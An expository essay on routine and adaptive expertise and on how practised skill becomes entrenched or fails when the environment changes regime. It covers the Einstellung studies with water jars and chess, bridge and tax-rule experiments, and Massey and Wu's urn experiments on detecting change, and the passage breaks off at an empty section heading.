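# Routine and adaptive expertise when the environment changes regime

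## Two kinds of expertise and what a change of regime is

Expertise is the skill and knowledge a person builds up through long practice in one field. Psychologists distinguish two forms. Routine expertise is fast, accurate performance on familiar kinds of problem using well-practised procedures. Adaptive expertise is the ability to understand why those procedures work, and to change them or invent others when conditions are new. As long as conditions stay as they were during training, an observer can hardly tell the two apart, because both produce quick and correct work. The difference shows when conditions change, and twenty years of experience may then help one person and mislead another. Investors, doctors and engineers all face this problem, and people who try to judge what AI systems can do have recently begun to face it too.

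### The farmer and the greenhouse

The distinction between routine and adaptive expertise began in the study of children. The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki wanted to know how people who start with few or no explicit rules become competent at something through repetition. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) starts from the observation that people manage quite well in a familiar environment without understanding what they do. People who understand a skill, in the paper's sense, can explain why it works, tell which variations would also work, or modify it when the constraints change. These abilities depend on what Hatano and Inagaki called conceptual knowledge, a mental model of the thing the procedure acts on that people can run in their heads to predict unfamiliar cases. When a procedure reaches its limits, people without such a model have only trial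 and error and small adjustments.

Their adaptive expert is a farmer who starts with the conventional methods for growing rice or corn, watches how the plants respond in different seasons, and forms an idea of what a plant needs. He can then probably cope with odd weather or a plant disease, and less experienced farmers may come to him for advice. Their routine expert is an amateur gardener who grows Saint Paulia (African violets) by following instructions, in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity automatically. The gardener may do this hundreds of times without learning which conditions the flower likes or what the fertiliser contains. Such a skill, they wrote, is useful "only as long as the object and its constraints are constant". The best-known illustration, which does not appear in the 1984 text, is a pair of sushi experts, one of whom excels at following a fixed recipe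 while the other prepares sushi creatively. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter in a National Academies Press survey of research on learning, gives this example and cites the book version of the argument, Hatano and Inagaki (1986).

Conceptual knowledge can grow out of practice. Once a person can do the work with little attention, they may start to ask why a step is there. To answer, they need data, meaning some experience of how outcomes change when actions or circumstances change, and a model that helps them choose which variables to watch. The model can be very rough. Hatano and Inagaki cite a five-year-old girl who had tried to grow a flower, compared her results with her friends', and concluded that flowers, like men, fall down if they eat nothing and become ill if they eat too much.

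Hatano and Inagaki suggested three reasons why some people get that far and others do not. The first is how much the material itself varies, which they called built-in randomness. No two seasons are the same for a traditional farmer, and a home cook often lacks the pan or the size of onion that the recipe assumes, so both must alter the procedure and see what happens. A recipe that calls for one and a half cups of onion processed at dial 2 of a food processor removes this chance to learn, and they suspected that modern technology generally has the same effect. The second reason is that people experiment with a procedure when little depends on the result, but keep to the safe version when a reward depends on it. Hatano and Inagaki had indirect evidence of their own for this: college students who expected an evaluation of their translation of an English letter spent longer on it and looked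 up more words, yet did less to draw out what the letter implied. The third reason is the group a person belongs to. A group that values understanding encourages its members to experiment and explain, while one that values prompt results treats the question "why" as a distraction.

Routine expertise is still valuable. Grand experts at the abacus learn to calculate on an imagined one, often faster than on a real one. In Hatano's experiments, they could repeat a series of 15 digits forwards or backwards, but they could remember only about seven letters of the alphabet or names of fruit, which is normal. Third-graders who took abacus lessons after school became faster and more accurate at written addition and subtraction, but they didn't understand carrying and borrowing any better than before.

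The two psychologists did not test the distinction, as they ran no experiment comparing how routine and adaptive experts handled the same change. The farmer is an illustration, and they described their three reasons as speculations on "scanty" evidence. Hatano then looked for evidence in a project on abacus calculation, piano playing and the rearing of animals that ran from 1984 to 1986, but the results went against him. He reported in *Acquisition of conceptual knowledge and metacognitive belief in the course of expertise* that expertise in these fields seldom produced conceptual knowledge. Abacus experts solved all sorts of sums quickly but ignored simpler shortcuts available to them. Young children who kept goldfish learned some of the procedures but generally gained no understanding that carried over to other animals. The abacus result fits easily with the 1984 argument, since beads never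 vary. The goldfish result is harder to reconcile with it, because living animals vary much as rice plants do, and by that argument the children should have been closer to the farmer than to the gardener.

Hatano still held the theory in a later encyclopedia entry on expertise, written with Ericsson and Hoffman, but stated it cautiously. They wrote that people who make the same products for years are likely to become routine experts, while people whose work must meet changing demands are likely to acquire adaptive skills. They said only that adaptive experts are "assumed" to have the conceptual knowledge behind adaptiveness. *Re-examining the integration of routine and adaptive expertise* argues that all skilled movement has an adaptive component, which would make the difference one of degree.

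Hatano and Inagaki also did not ask how the farmer would fare if the climate changed permanently. He copes with odd weather and plant disease, but these are temporary, and rice otherwise grows as it always has. Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues (2014), in *How experts deal with novel situations*, reviewed 21 studies of adaptive expertise and adaptive performance and found little consensus on what makes a situation novel. Some researchers mean changed job requirements, some mean more complex tasks, and some mean a move from common cases to exceptional ones. One questionnaire used in several of the studies treats handling emergencies and learning new technologies, among other things, as parts of the same ability. They may be separate abilities, since a nurse may be excellent in an emergency and still keep using a treatment that has stopped working.

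### Noise, rare cases and breaks

An invented example helps to keep these things apart. A forecaster reads the height of a river at a town bridge from the rain that has fallen in the hills. Over twenty years she has learned a rule, whether or not she would write it this way:

height in metres = 1 + 0.05 × rain in millimetres

With no rain the river stands at 1 m, and 100 mm of rain brings it to 6 m. Then engineers complete a new dam upstream, which holds back part of the runoff from every storm. The slope of the rule drops from 0.05 to 0.02 m per mm, and the same 100 mm of rain now brings the river to 3 m.

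A regime is a period in which the relations between cues, actions and outcomes stay the same. Here the cue is the rain, the outcome is the height of the river, and the action is issuing or withholding a warning. Kahneman and Klein use a similar idea in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They call an environment "high-validity" if there are stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. These relationships can be stable without being certain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as high-validity because the best moves reliably improve a player's chances, even though any single hand can go wrong.

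A change of regime, which econometricians call a structural break, is a lasting change in those relations. "Lasting" has no fixed length in years, but a sensible reading is that the new relation holds long enough to be worth learning. The dam caused a change of this kind. Two other things can produce a surprising reading at the bridge without a structural break.

One is noise. Wind, the state of the soil and small gauge errors scatter the readings by, say, 0.3 m around the line, so that 100 mm of rain gives 5.8 m one month and 6.2 m another. The forecaster should not respond to this scatter, because redrawing her line after every miss would fit it to the noise and make her forecasts worse.

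The other is a rare case. Suppose that one night fallen trees jam the channel upstream and hold the water back, so the river at the bridge reaches only 3 m after 100 mm of rain. The rule's error is ten times the usual scatter. But the jam clears, and the next 100 mm brings the river to 6 m again. The right response is to handle that night separately and keep the rule.

The jam and the dam both produce a reading of 3 m where the rule gives 6 m, so nobody could tell from that reading alone which had occurred. The forecaster would need to see how the river responds to later storms or know something about it from another source. A break can also be hard to distinguish from noise. After 10 mm of rain the old rule gives 1.5 m and the new one 1.2 m, a gap no larger than the ordinary scatter, so in a dry year she might keep using the old rule for months and it would seem to work.

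Hatano and Inagaki's distinction should begin to matter here too. Of two forecasters with identical records, one might know only which heights go with which rainfalls, while the other also knows that the slope of the line reflects how much of the rain runs off the hills and reaches the bridge. On hearing about the dam, the second forecaster can work out that the slope must fall, and can distrust her own figures before the first storm arrives. She can't work out the new slope of 0.02 without measurements, but if she is confident that the line still starts at 1 m, a single heavy storm is nearly enough to determine it. A height of 3 m after 100 mm of rain implies a slope of 0.02, give or take 0.003 for the scatter. The first forecaster must wait until her forecasts have missed repeatedly and then adjust by trial and error. The theory predicts this difference, but laboratory work on rigidity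 suggests that long practice can keep even people who understand the task giving the old answer.

### Five things that can change

The dam changes one part of the forecaster's environment. Other events would change other parts, and how much she would have to relearn depends on the event.

1. The usual level can change. Builders put a weir just below the bridge and the river stands a metre higher in all weathers, so that height = 2 + 0.05 × rain. Every forecast is now wrong by the same 1 m, and once she sees this she can repair the rule by adding a metre to it.

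2. The relation between cue and outcome can change, as it does with the dam. Here the error grows with the rain: 0.3 m after 10 mm, 1.5 m after 50 mm, 3 m after 100 mm. No constant correction will fix it, and the forecasts go most wrong in the big storms, where the town most needs them.

3. The rules or goals can change. The river behaves as it always did, but the town builds houses on low ground and wants a warning at 4 m where it used to want one at 5 m. Her heights are still right. Her habit of raising the alarm at 80 mm of rain is wrong, because the new trigger is 60 mm.

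4. The kinds of case that occur can change. She learned on storms of up to 100 mm, and now storms of 150 mm arrive. The rule gives 8.5 m for these. That may even be correct, but she has never seen one, and if the river spills over its banks at 7 m the figure is badly off. Strictly speaking, the relation between rain and height is the same as before. For the forecaster the effect is much like that of a break, since the part of the relation she knows no longer covers the storms she gets.

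5. The rate of change itself can change. The operators of the dam start to reset its gates every year, so the slope is 0.02 one year, 0.035 the next and 0.01 the year after. In the old days, the more years of records she averaged, the better her estimate of the slope. Now a twenty-year average describes no year in particular, and this season's few storms tell her more than all the earlier ones together. The thing that has gone out of date is her sense of how long a rule lasts.

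Real events mix these kinds of change. A dam would probably lower the slope, steady the level in dry months and change where the town wants to build, all within a few years. The list still helps identify which part of someone's experience no longer applies. For example, everything the forecaster knows about the river remains true after a change of goals, but even a newly corrected rule deserves little confidence after a change in the rate of change.

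### What a break does to intuition

Kahneman and Klein, following the psychologist Herbert Simon, describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue calls up something stored in memory that supplies the answer. Reliable intuition therefore requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and prolonged practice in that environment, with rapid and unequivocal feedback, to learn them.

A break removes the regularity at once. On the day the dam closes, the heights that the forecaster associates with heavy rain are all wrong, although the river is as orderly as before under a rule that she has not learned. She has no practice under the new rule, and for a while she also lacks useful feedback, because each early miss could be scatter or another jam. She cannot tell from her confidence that the rule has changed. Kahneman and Klein point out that correct intuitions feel no different from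 faulty ones, and she will think of 6 m as quickly when 100 mm of rain falls after the dam closes as she did before.

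## How practised skill becomes tied to familiar conditions

In her first year at a bridge, a river forecaster had to work out how high the water would rise after a storm. Twenty years later, the figure comes to mind at once. Psychologists call this shift automatisation, and their accounts of how it happens also explain why the answer still comes to mind after it has stopped being right.

### How practice turns reasoning into a response

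The American psychologist John Anderson built his theory, ACT-R, around rules called productions, which have the form "if the situation looks like this, do that". A learner begins with facts and general instructions, which take effort to apply. Practice turns these into productions, and a run of small productions that always occur together merges into one larger production, a step Anderson called compilation. Productions that bring good results also grow stronger than competing ones. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, describe the end result as fast and accurate performance in familiar situations.

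Compilation can leave out the numbers a rule depends on. As a beginner, the forecaster reads the gauge, multiplies by 0.05, adds 1 and compares the result with 5 m, the level at which the town wants a warning. Twenty years later, she has compiled these steps into a single rule to raise the alarm if 80 mm or more has fallen. The rule no longer includes the 0.05, so she never reaches a step at which she might ask whether that number is still right.

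Gordon Logan's instance theory explains the same gain in speed by memory alone. A person starts with a general method that is slow but works. Each time they solve a problem, they store a memory of it. The next time, the general method and all the stored memories start together, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. The more memories there are, the more likely it is that one of them is quick, so after enough practice a memory nearly always finishes before the general method.

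Suppose the forecaster remembers sixty storms of about 100 mm, all of which brought the river close to 6 m. The first such storm after the dam closes adds one memory of 3 m. If all the memories were equally quick to come to mind, she would think of 3 m first about once in 61 times, and at three such storms a year it would take twenty years for the two answers to come equally often. Recent memories probably come to mind faster than old ones, so this is a worst case, but one or two surprises still have little effect when she has so many older memories.

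On either theory, automatic responses are quick and hard to hold back, and they depend on consistent practice. Walter Schneider and Arthur Fisk showed that mostly consistent practice is enough, though researchers had at first thought that the same cue must always call for the same action. A regime provides this consistency, and Hatano and Inagaki's automatic greenhouse provides about as much as a gardener could get.

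Research on chess masters, however, gives reason to expect that stronger players are less likely to get stuck in one way of thinking. Herbert Simon, William Chase and Fernand Gobet argued that players store patterns of pieces, called chunks, in ever finer detail and link each pattern to possible moves. On this view, stronger players know more alternatives and are better at telling similar positions apart.

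### Luchins's water jars

In the classic experiment on this kind of trap, in 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers with no expertise to measure out amounts of water with three unmarked jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reproduces one of the problems, in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then use the other two to pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice, which leaves 100.

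Luchins gave people five problems that could be solved with this method, followed by two that also had a much shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 units. More than 80% of the participants missed the short method and kept using the long one.

He then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve. For example, with jars of 30, 80 and 4 units and a target of 26, the long method leaves 42, while 30 − 4 gives the answer. Among people who had done the practice problems, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group who had skipped them. The long method had worked on every practice problem, but it kept most of the first group from solving this one.

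In the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps a person from finding a better one.

Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference once people had solved a single problem by the long method, but he offered no systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil (2009) tested it in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*. They gave 81 undergraduates 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems before the test problems. Practice made the students faster but less flexible. Those who did forty problems took about 18 seconds on the last one, while those who did only one took about 32 seconds. On the problem that only the short method could solve, 95% of the students with no practice succeeded, as did everyone who had done five or ten problems, but only 75% succeeded after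 twenty and 43% after forty.

Groups averaged only thirteen or fourteen students, so each percentage is rough, though the downward trend across all the test problems was strong. The results also differ a good deal from Luchins's. After five practice problems, nearly two-thirds of his participants failed, but none of Crooks and McNeil's did. Their participants needed about forty practice problems before a similar share failed. The strength of the effect seems to depend on who takes part and how the session is run, so the 64% figure should not be treated as a constant. The method people use may matter too. *Strategy Specificity as a Predictor of Mental Set*, by Winter and Ohlsson, identified several strategies for the jar problems and found that the effect was related to how specific the strategy was.

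Some theorists had predicted that flexibility would fall at first and then recover, because a fully automatic method frees attention for reflecting on the task. Crooks and McNeil found no recovery within forty problems, but working professionals have had far more practice than that, and the recovery could come later.

### Chess experts and the familiar mate

Chess is a good place to study how skill becomes tied to familiar conditions, because players have numerical ratings and many have practised for decades. Pertti Saariluoma (1990) used the smothered mate, a sequence that nearly every trained player knows. The attacker gives up the queen to draw an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, then delivers checkmate with a knight. Saariluoma gave twelve players four problems that the smothered mate solves, and then a position in which it still worked but two shorter mates were also available.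 Ten of the twelve missed both. He then had half of the players practise one of the shorter mates and half the other, and showed them the same position again. Each group found the mate it had practised and missed the other one.

In another experiment he gave six players positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. They chose the familiar solution 67% of the time and the better one 11% of the time. He gave a matched group the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution failed, and 69% of that group found the better solution.

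Most of Saariluoma's players were not very strong, and in the smothered-mate study he told them to find a checkmate as fast as possible. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recruited 34 stronger players, from Candidate Masters to Grand Masters, and gave them as much time as they wanted. They showed the players a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three, and asked them to find the shortest win while thinking aloud. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

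All six Grand Masters found the short mate, compared with three of the six International Masters, two of the eleven Masters and none of the eleven Candidate Masters. Every player who had missed it found it when the bishop was on a different square, so they had the necessary knowledge and had been blocked only by another good solution.

The researchers used the rating scale, on which the average player has 1500 points and one standard deviation is 200, to measure the size of the effect. They gave the position with the moved bishop to 24 weaker players to find which weaker group matched each expert group's success rate. In a second experiment, they used positions typical of ordinary games and asked only for the best move. The table shows the share of each group that found the best solution. In each row, the weaker group is three standard deviations, or 600 points, below the experts.

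| Experts, familiar solution present | Found the best solution | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | Found the best solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | |
| International Masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | Class C (average) | 0% |
| *Second experiment, mean of four positions* | | | |
| International and Grand Masters | 92% | Class A | 91% |
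| Masters | 69% | Class B | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | 35% | Class C (average) | 47% |

A player normally has almost no chance against someone 600 points stronger, so this is a large loss. The first experiment is weaker evidence for its exact size, because 50% of the International Masters is only three people, and two groups both scoring 0% shows only that they found their problem too hard. The second experiment averaged over four positions with twelve experts in each group, and the gap was much the same. On an easier fifth position, all the experts found the best move despite the familiar one. A familiar solution therefore does the most harm when the better one is hard to see.

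In a third experiment, the familiar answer was to reject a plan. Bilalić and his colleagues showed three positions in turn to twelve specialists in one chess opening. In the first, a standard plan works. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails, as all twelve knew. In the third, the bishop is still on that square, but a knight has also moved and the plan works again. Four of the five Grand Masters found it. The fifth and all seven weaker players did not, although most of them mentioned the plan before dismissing it. They had learned that a bishop on that square rules out the plan, which is true only if the knight is on its usual square. The forecaster has the same difficulty when a cue looks the same but no longer implies what it used to.

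### What the players were looking at

In the first experiment, all the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. Those who failed to find one spent eight or nine seconds looking, about as long as those who succeeded, so stopping at the first good idea does not explain their failure.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) therefore recorded the eye movements of Candidate Masters in a further study, *Why good thoughts block better ones*. Some squares matter only for the smothered mate and others only for the three-move mate, so the researchers could see which solution a player was looking at. The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes stayed mainly on the squares of the smothered mate until they gave up, and none found the shorter one. A different group saw the position with the moved bishop. They looked about equally at both sets of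 squares at first, then began to concentrate on the squares that mattered for the solution shortly before announcing it.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) describe the mechanism in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. A familiar feature calls up a schema, the organised knowledge a person has for that kind of situation. The schema directs attention to whatever is relevant to it. Most of what the person then notices fits the schema, so the schema seems right. Features that might have suggested something else get little attention. The person is sincerely looking, so this doesn't feel like bias. When the researchers told chess players afterwards that the three-move mate had been there all along, one insisted that it must have been a different problem.

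The effect also persisted after its cause was removed. Players who had already struggled with the original position took 78 seconds to find the short mate after the bishop moved. Players of similar strength who saw only the changed position took 37 seconds, although they knew the position less well.

The original eye-tracking group had only five players. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, recorded the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 ordinary club players in Canada. In one position, a familiar move was good but another was better, and eight people in each group chose the familiar move. Those eight experts kept looking at the same corner of the board. The nine who found the better move also started in that corner but gradually looked elsewhere. This supports the account of attention, though the evidence comes from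 a single position.

In a magazine article, Bilalić and McLeod report a similar pattern in medicine. Radiologists who find one abnormality on a chest X-ray often miss a second that they would see immediately if it were alone. They also present many other biases, including the tendency to look for evidence that confirms one's opinion, as variations of the Einstellung effect. The experiments don't go that far, and in their 2010 paper with Gobet they left the question of whether other biases work in the same way to future research.

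### When the rules themselves change

The rules stayed the same in both the water-jar problems and the chess positions, so neither involves a change of regime. A better answer was always available, and the chess experts already knew how to find it. A change of regime is harsher because it can make the practised answer wrong. There are only a few studies of experts whose rules had changed.

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) had bridge experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only the surface, as renaming the suits would. Others affected the game's deep structure, meaning the relations between a player's choices and their consequences. The novices suffered more from surface changes, while the experts suffered more than the novices from deep changes. Anderson's account would predict this result. Experts can still use their rules after a surface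 change once they have translated the new names, but a deep change affects the rules themselves. Novices have few such rules and depend more on how the cards look.

Accountants deal with rule changes in their normal work. Garry Marchant and colleagues (1991) had expert accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, and then asked them to apply it. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly, a result Wiley (1998) cites in *Expertise as mental set*. The experts had presumably allowed those deductions many times, and the old response seems to have come first. For someone in a field whose rules change, this is more troubling than the chess results, because the experts had just read the new rule.

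Wiley's own experiments concern interference from knowledge rather than a change of rules. Participants looked for one word that goes with three others. Given "plate", "broken" and "shot", for example, a baseball fan may think of "home plate", but the answer is "glass". People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on items where baseball suggested a wrong answer, and the effect grew with their knowledge. Since they were not experts at word puzzles, the result shows more about how hard it is to set well-practised knowledge aside than about how experts cope in their own field.

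One often-cited finding of this kind has not held up well. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt (1995) reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted container. A more carefully controlled replication in 1997 found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

### Cognitive entrenchment and its critics

In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), the organisational researcher Erik Dane defines cognitive entrenchment, his term for the rigidity of experts, as a high level of stability in a person's schemas for their field. Earlier research suggests that people lose flexibility as they gain expertise. Dane proposes that entrenchment also depends on a person's task environment and where they direct their attention. If so, a person can be highly expert without being badly entrenched,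 and Dane argues that experts can get round the rigidity.

In the chess results, Grand Masters were the hardest players to trap, which goes against the simpler view that expertise alone makes people rigid. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is more expertise. They also point to flexibility in skills far more automatic than chess. Experienced typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and expert table tennis players adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight.

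This objection does not refute Dane's version. Chess players meet new positions in almost every game, so their task environment is varied and, on his account, should entrench them less. Bilalić and his colleagues acknowledge that chess may not be the best place to look for rigid experts. But Dane's proposal could explain almost any result after the fact if researchers call the environment varied when experts adapt and stable when they do not. A fair test would measure how varied the environment is before measuring how the experts perform, which the chess and bridge studies did not do.

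The advice to acquire more expertise also goes further than the evidence. The chess studies compared different people at different levels and did not follow players as they improved, so flexible players may be the ones who become Grand Masters. The researchers explained the Grand Masters' performance by a better-stocked memory, in which even rare solutions came to mind within seconds. That is a great advantage when the right answer is a rare one from the same game, but after a change of regime the right answer may be one that nobody has yet met and so could not have learned from past play.

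Bridge experts still beat novices under the altered rules, even though the change hurt the experts more. Suppose an expert's score falls from 80 points to 60 under the new rules, while a novice's falls from 40 to 35. The expert has lost four times as many points but is still far ahead. The expert is therefore the better partner for the altered game, but a prediction based on past scores would be further off for the expert than for the novice. How long the expert takes to win back the lost points is a separate question. Marchant's accountants don't fit this pattern, because the novices there did better than the experts.

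Bilalić and his colleagues also question whether such studies concern experts at all, arguing that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game in which bridge experts are not experts. This is reasonable as a definition, and it fits Wiley's baseball fans well. It is less convincing for the bridge players, who could hardly have stayed ahead of the novices if the new game had been wholly foreign to them. It also fits the accountants poorly, because the law had changed within their own field and their clients would still expect them to know it. If every lasting change of rules created a new domain, experts could never, by definition, be inflexible in their own domain after a change of regime.

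The evidence for entrenchment is strong when an expert has a good familiar answer and the better one is hard to see. The evidence is thinner and mixed when the rules change. In one study, experts' performance dropped more than novices' but was still better, while in another, experts did worse than novices.

### Why an acceptable answer ends the search

Sheridan and Reingold gave their players three further positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. None of the 17 experts chose it, and most of the club players avoided it. In the earlier position, where the familiar move was good but second best, eight of the same 17 experts had chosen it. The players could drop a familiar idea when they saw that it failed, but some kept to it when it worked and a better move was available.

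Learners usually notice when an old habit harms a new task, because their performance drops. A typist who hits the wrong key, for example, sees the wrong letter and knows to stop. With the Einstellung effect, performance does not drop, or not by enough to attract attention, because the familiar method still works. A chess player who has found a smothered mate sees a won game, and Luchins's participants measured out exactly the right amount of water. Nothing in either result suggests that a better method exists.

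In Crooks and McNeil's study, more students used the short method after meeting a single problem that the long method could not solve. Before that problem, 24 of the 81 students used the short method on both of the problems that allowed either. Afterwards, 44 did so on two more such problems. Among those who had practised the long method forty times, however, the share rose only from 7% to 29%. Some had still not found the short method, and the most practised students seemed to go back to the long one as soon as it worked again.

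A failure also helps only if the person recognises it. In one position in Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move leads to a forced loss. Only 13% of Candidate Masters found the best move there, their worst result on any of the four harder positions, and Grand Masters and International Masters also did worse there than on the others. The loss was some moves away, and the familiar move presumably looked fine. Outside chess, unrecognised failures like this are the more worrying kind. James Reason (1990) showed that experienced operators, such as controllers at nuclear power stations, cause many accidents by continuing a practised routine after a malfunction has made it inappropriate.

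Stopping at a good enough answer is sensible in a stable regime. Suppose it takes ten minutes to look for a better method, and finding one would save two hours. The search is worthwhile only if the chance of success is more than one in twelve. Someone with long experience has probably found most of the good methods already. If their chance is one in a hundred, ten minutes of searching saves 1.2 minutes on average. After a change of regime the chance might be one in three, and the same search would save 40 minutes on average. But as long as the old method gives acceptable results, the person has no sign that the odds have changed, so they still don't search.

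Experts also underestimate how likely they are to overlook a better solution. Bilalić and his colleagues showed twelve strong players both solutions to the smothered-mate position and asked how many others would find the shorter one. They expected 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters to find it, but only 18% and 0% did. One of the twelve advised the researchers to use a harder problem because no Master would miss the short mate.

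## How people notice that conditions have changed

People may not notice a change of regime while a familiar method still gives acceptable results. When results do get worse, they have to decide whether conditions have changed or they have had bad luck, and either mistake can be harmful. In the late 1970s the American bicycle maker Schwinn thought the mountain bike was a fad and responded slowly. It lost its lead in the American market as a result, and the delay contributed to its later bankruptcy. In the late 1980s Xerox saw Japanese semiconductor manufacturers moving towards a method based on X-rays, concluded that the technology was changing, and shifted significant resources to the method. Years later the industry had still not adopted it.

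Cade Massey and George Wu, who study decision making, tell both stories in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005) but warn readers to treat them with caution. The outcomes alone do not show whether Schwinn's managers reasoned badly or made a sensible decision that turned out badly. Judging how well people detect change requires a task in which the right answer can be calculated at every step, so Massey and Wu adapted one from laboratory research of the 1960s and 1970s.

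### Two urns and a hidden switch

A computer draws red and blue balls, one at a time, from an urn that holds mostly red ones. Before each draw, including the first, it has a small, fixed chance of switching permanently to an urn that holds mostly blue ones. The participant sees the balls but not the urn, and after each ball estimates the probability that the switch has happened.

The right answer depends on the balls drawn, the chance of a switch before any one draw (the transition probability, q), and how strongly a single ball indicates which urn it came from (the diagnosticity, d). If the red urn is 60% red and the blue urn is 60% blue, drawing a blue ball is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from the blue urn as from the red one, so d = 1.5. If each urn is 90% its own colour, d = 9.

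The rule is easiest to state in odds. If p is the probability that the switch has already happened, the odds are o = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3.

Before the next draw, the computer may switch. The probability that it is now using the blue urn is p + (1 − p)q, because either it had switched already or it has just done so. The probability that it is still using the red urn is (1 − p)(1 − q). Dividing one by the other gives odds of (o + q)/(1 − q). The colour of the ball then multiplies these odds by d if it is blue and divides them by d if it is red:

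new odds after a blue ball = d × (o + q)/(1 − q)

new odds after a red ball = (o + q)/(1 − q) ÷ d

Suppose the first three balls are all blue. With q = 0.02 and d = 1.5, the odds start at 0 and become 1.5 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.031 after one ball, 0.077 after two and 0.149 after three, which is a probability of 13%. With q = 0.1 and d = 9, the odds are 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1 after one ball, 11 after two and 111 after three, which is a probability of 99%. The same three balls justify only mild suspicion in the first setting but near-certainty in the second. The table adds the two mixed cases.

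| Probability of a switch after three blue balls | 60/40 urns (d = 1.5) | 90/10 urns (d = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch unlikely (q = 0.02) | 13% | 95% |
| Switch more likely (q = 0.1) | 48% | 99% |

If the balls are informative, three of them nearly settle whether the regime has changed, whatever the value of q, the chance of a change before each draw. With weaker evidence, the probability that it has changed after three balls can be 13% or 48%, depending on q.

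Massey and Wu expected people to pay too little attention to both d and q. They drew on the work of the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who showed that people give too much weight to how striking evidence is and too little to how reliable it is. Suppose a coin favours either heads or tails by 70 to 30. Four heads in five flips looks more convincing than 32 heads in 60, but the longer series is slightly stronger evidence that the coin favours heads. The strength of the evidence depends on the surplus of heads over tails, which is three in the short series and four in the long one. In the urn task, the run of colours is the striking part, while d and q determine how much it means. Massey and Wu used the term system neglect for reacting mainly to the signals and too little to how reliable they are and how often change occurs.

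A person who says 60% after three blue balls, regardless of the urns, is 47 points too high in the stable, noisy setting and 39 points too low in the unstable, precise one. System neglect therefore predicts overreaction where change is rare and signals are poor, and underreaction where change is common and signals are clear. The prediction is relative, so it can hold even if people are too slow everywhere, as long as they are slowest in the unstable, precise settings.

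### Three experiments with the urns

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each saw eighteen series of ten balls. The urns were 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10, and the chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%. The screen showed these figures throughout, so the participants had all the information that the rule requires. Massey and Wu paid participants for accuracy, and they earned $11.62 on average. A person who followed the rule would have earned $14.23.

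Massey and Wu compared how far each new ball moved a participant's previous answer with how far it should have moved it. In the most unstable and precise setting, a blue ball should have added about 23 points, but the typical participant added 12. In the most stable and noisy setting, the figures were 6 and 2. On this measure, participants moved too little in eleven of the twelve settings. In points, the shortfall was larger in the unstable, precise setting, but it was smaller as a share of the correct movement.

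The better evidence for system neglect comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to the answers. The model estimates the chance of a switch (q) and the diagnosticity (d) that would make a person's answers correct. Participants behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were 10%, so they treated a tenfold difference as a threefold one. They treated a ball with a diagnosticity of 1.5 as if its diagnosticity were about 2, and a ball with a diagnosticity of 9 as if it were about 5.5.

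Ordinary slips could produce part of this pattern. If the right answer is 99%, almost every slip falls below it and looks like underreaction. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment, with 32 undergraduates, using series for which the right answer after six balls was always close to 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, the right answer is 41% for three reds followed by three blues from noisy urns with a 5% chance of a switch, and also for red, red, blue, red, blue, red from more precise urns with a 15% chance. Slips should affect both answers equally, but participants overestimated most in the stable, noisy settings and underestimated most in the unstable, precise ones. Of the 32 participants, 29 showed the predicted pattern in most comparisons.

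A third group of 50 students only had to predict the colour of the next ball, earning nine cents for each correct prediction. The best policy is to predict blue as soon as the probability of the blue urn passes 50%. In the most stable and noisy setting, students first predicted blue when the true probability averaged 11%. In the most unstable and precise setting, they waited until it averaged 90%. They were right 64% of the time, while the best policy would have been right 69% of the time.

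Students who predicted red or blue changed their predictions 42% more often than the rule required, while those who gave probabilities mostly adjusted them too little. Massey and Wu suggest that people who give a number start from their previous number and adjust it too little, whereas a prediction of red or blue can only stay the same or flip. Whether people seem to react too little or too much overall therefore depends partly on whether they are asked for a probability or a color. The difference between settings appeared in both tasks.

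### A repeat in the brain scanner, and a reviewer's doubts

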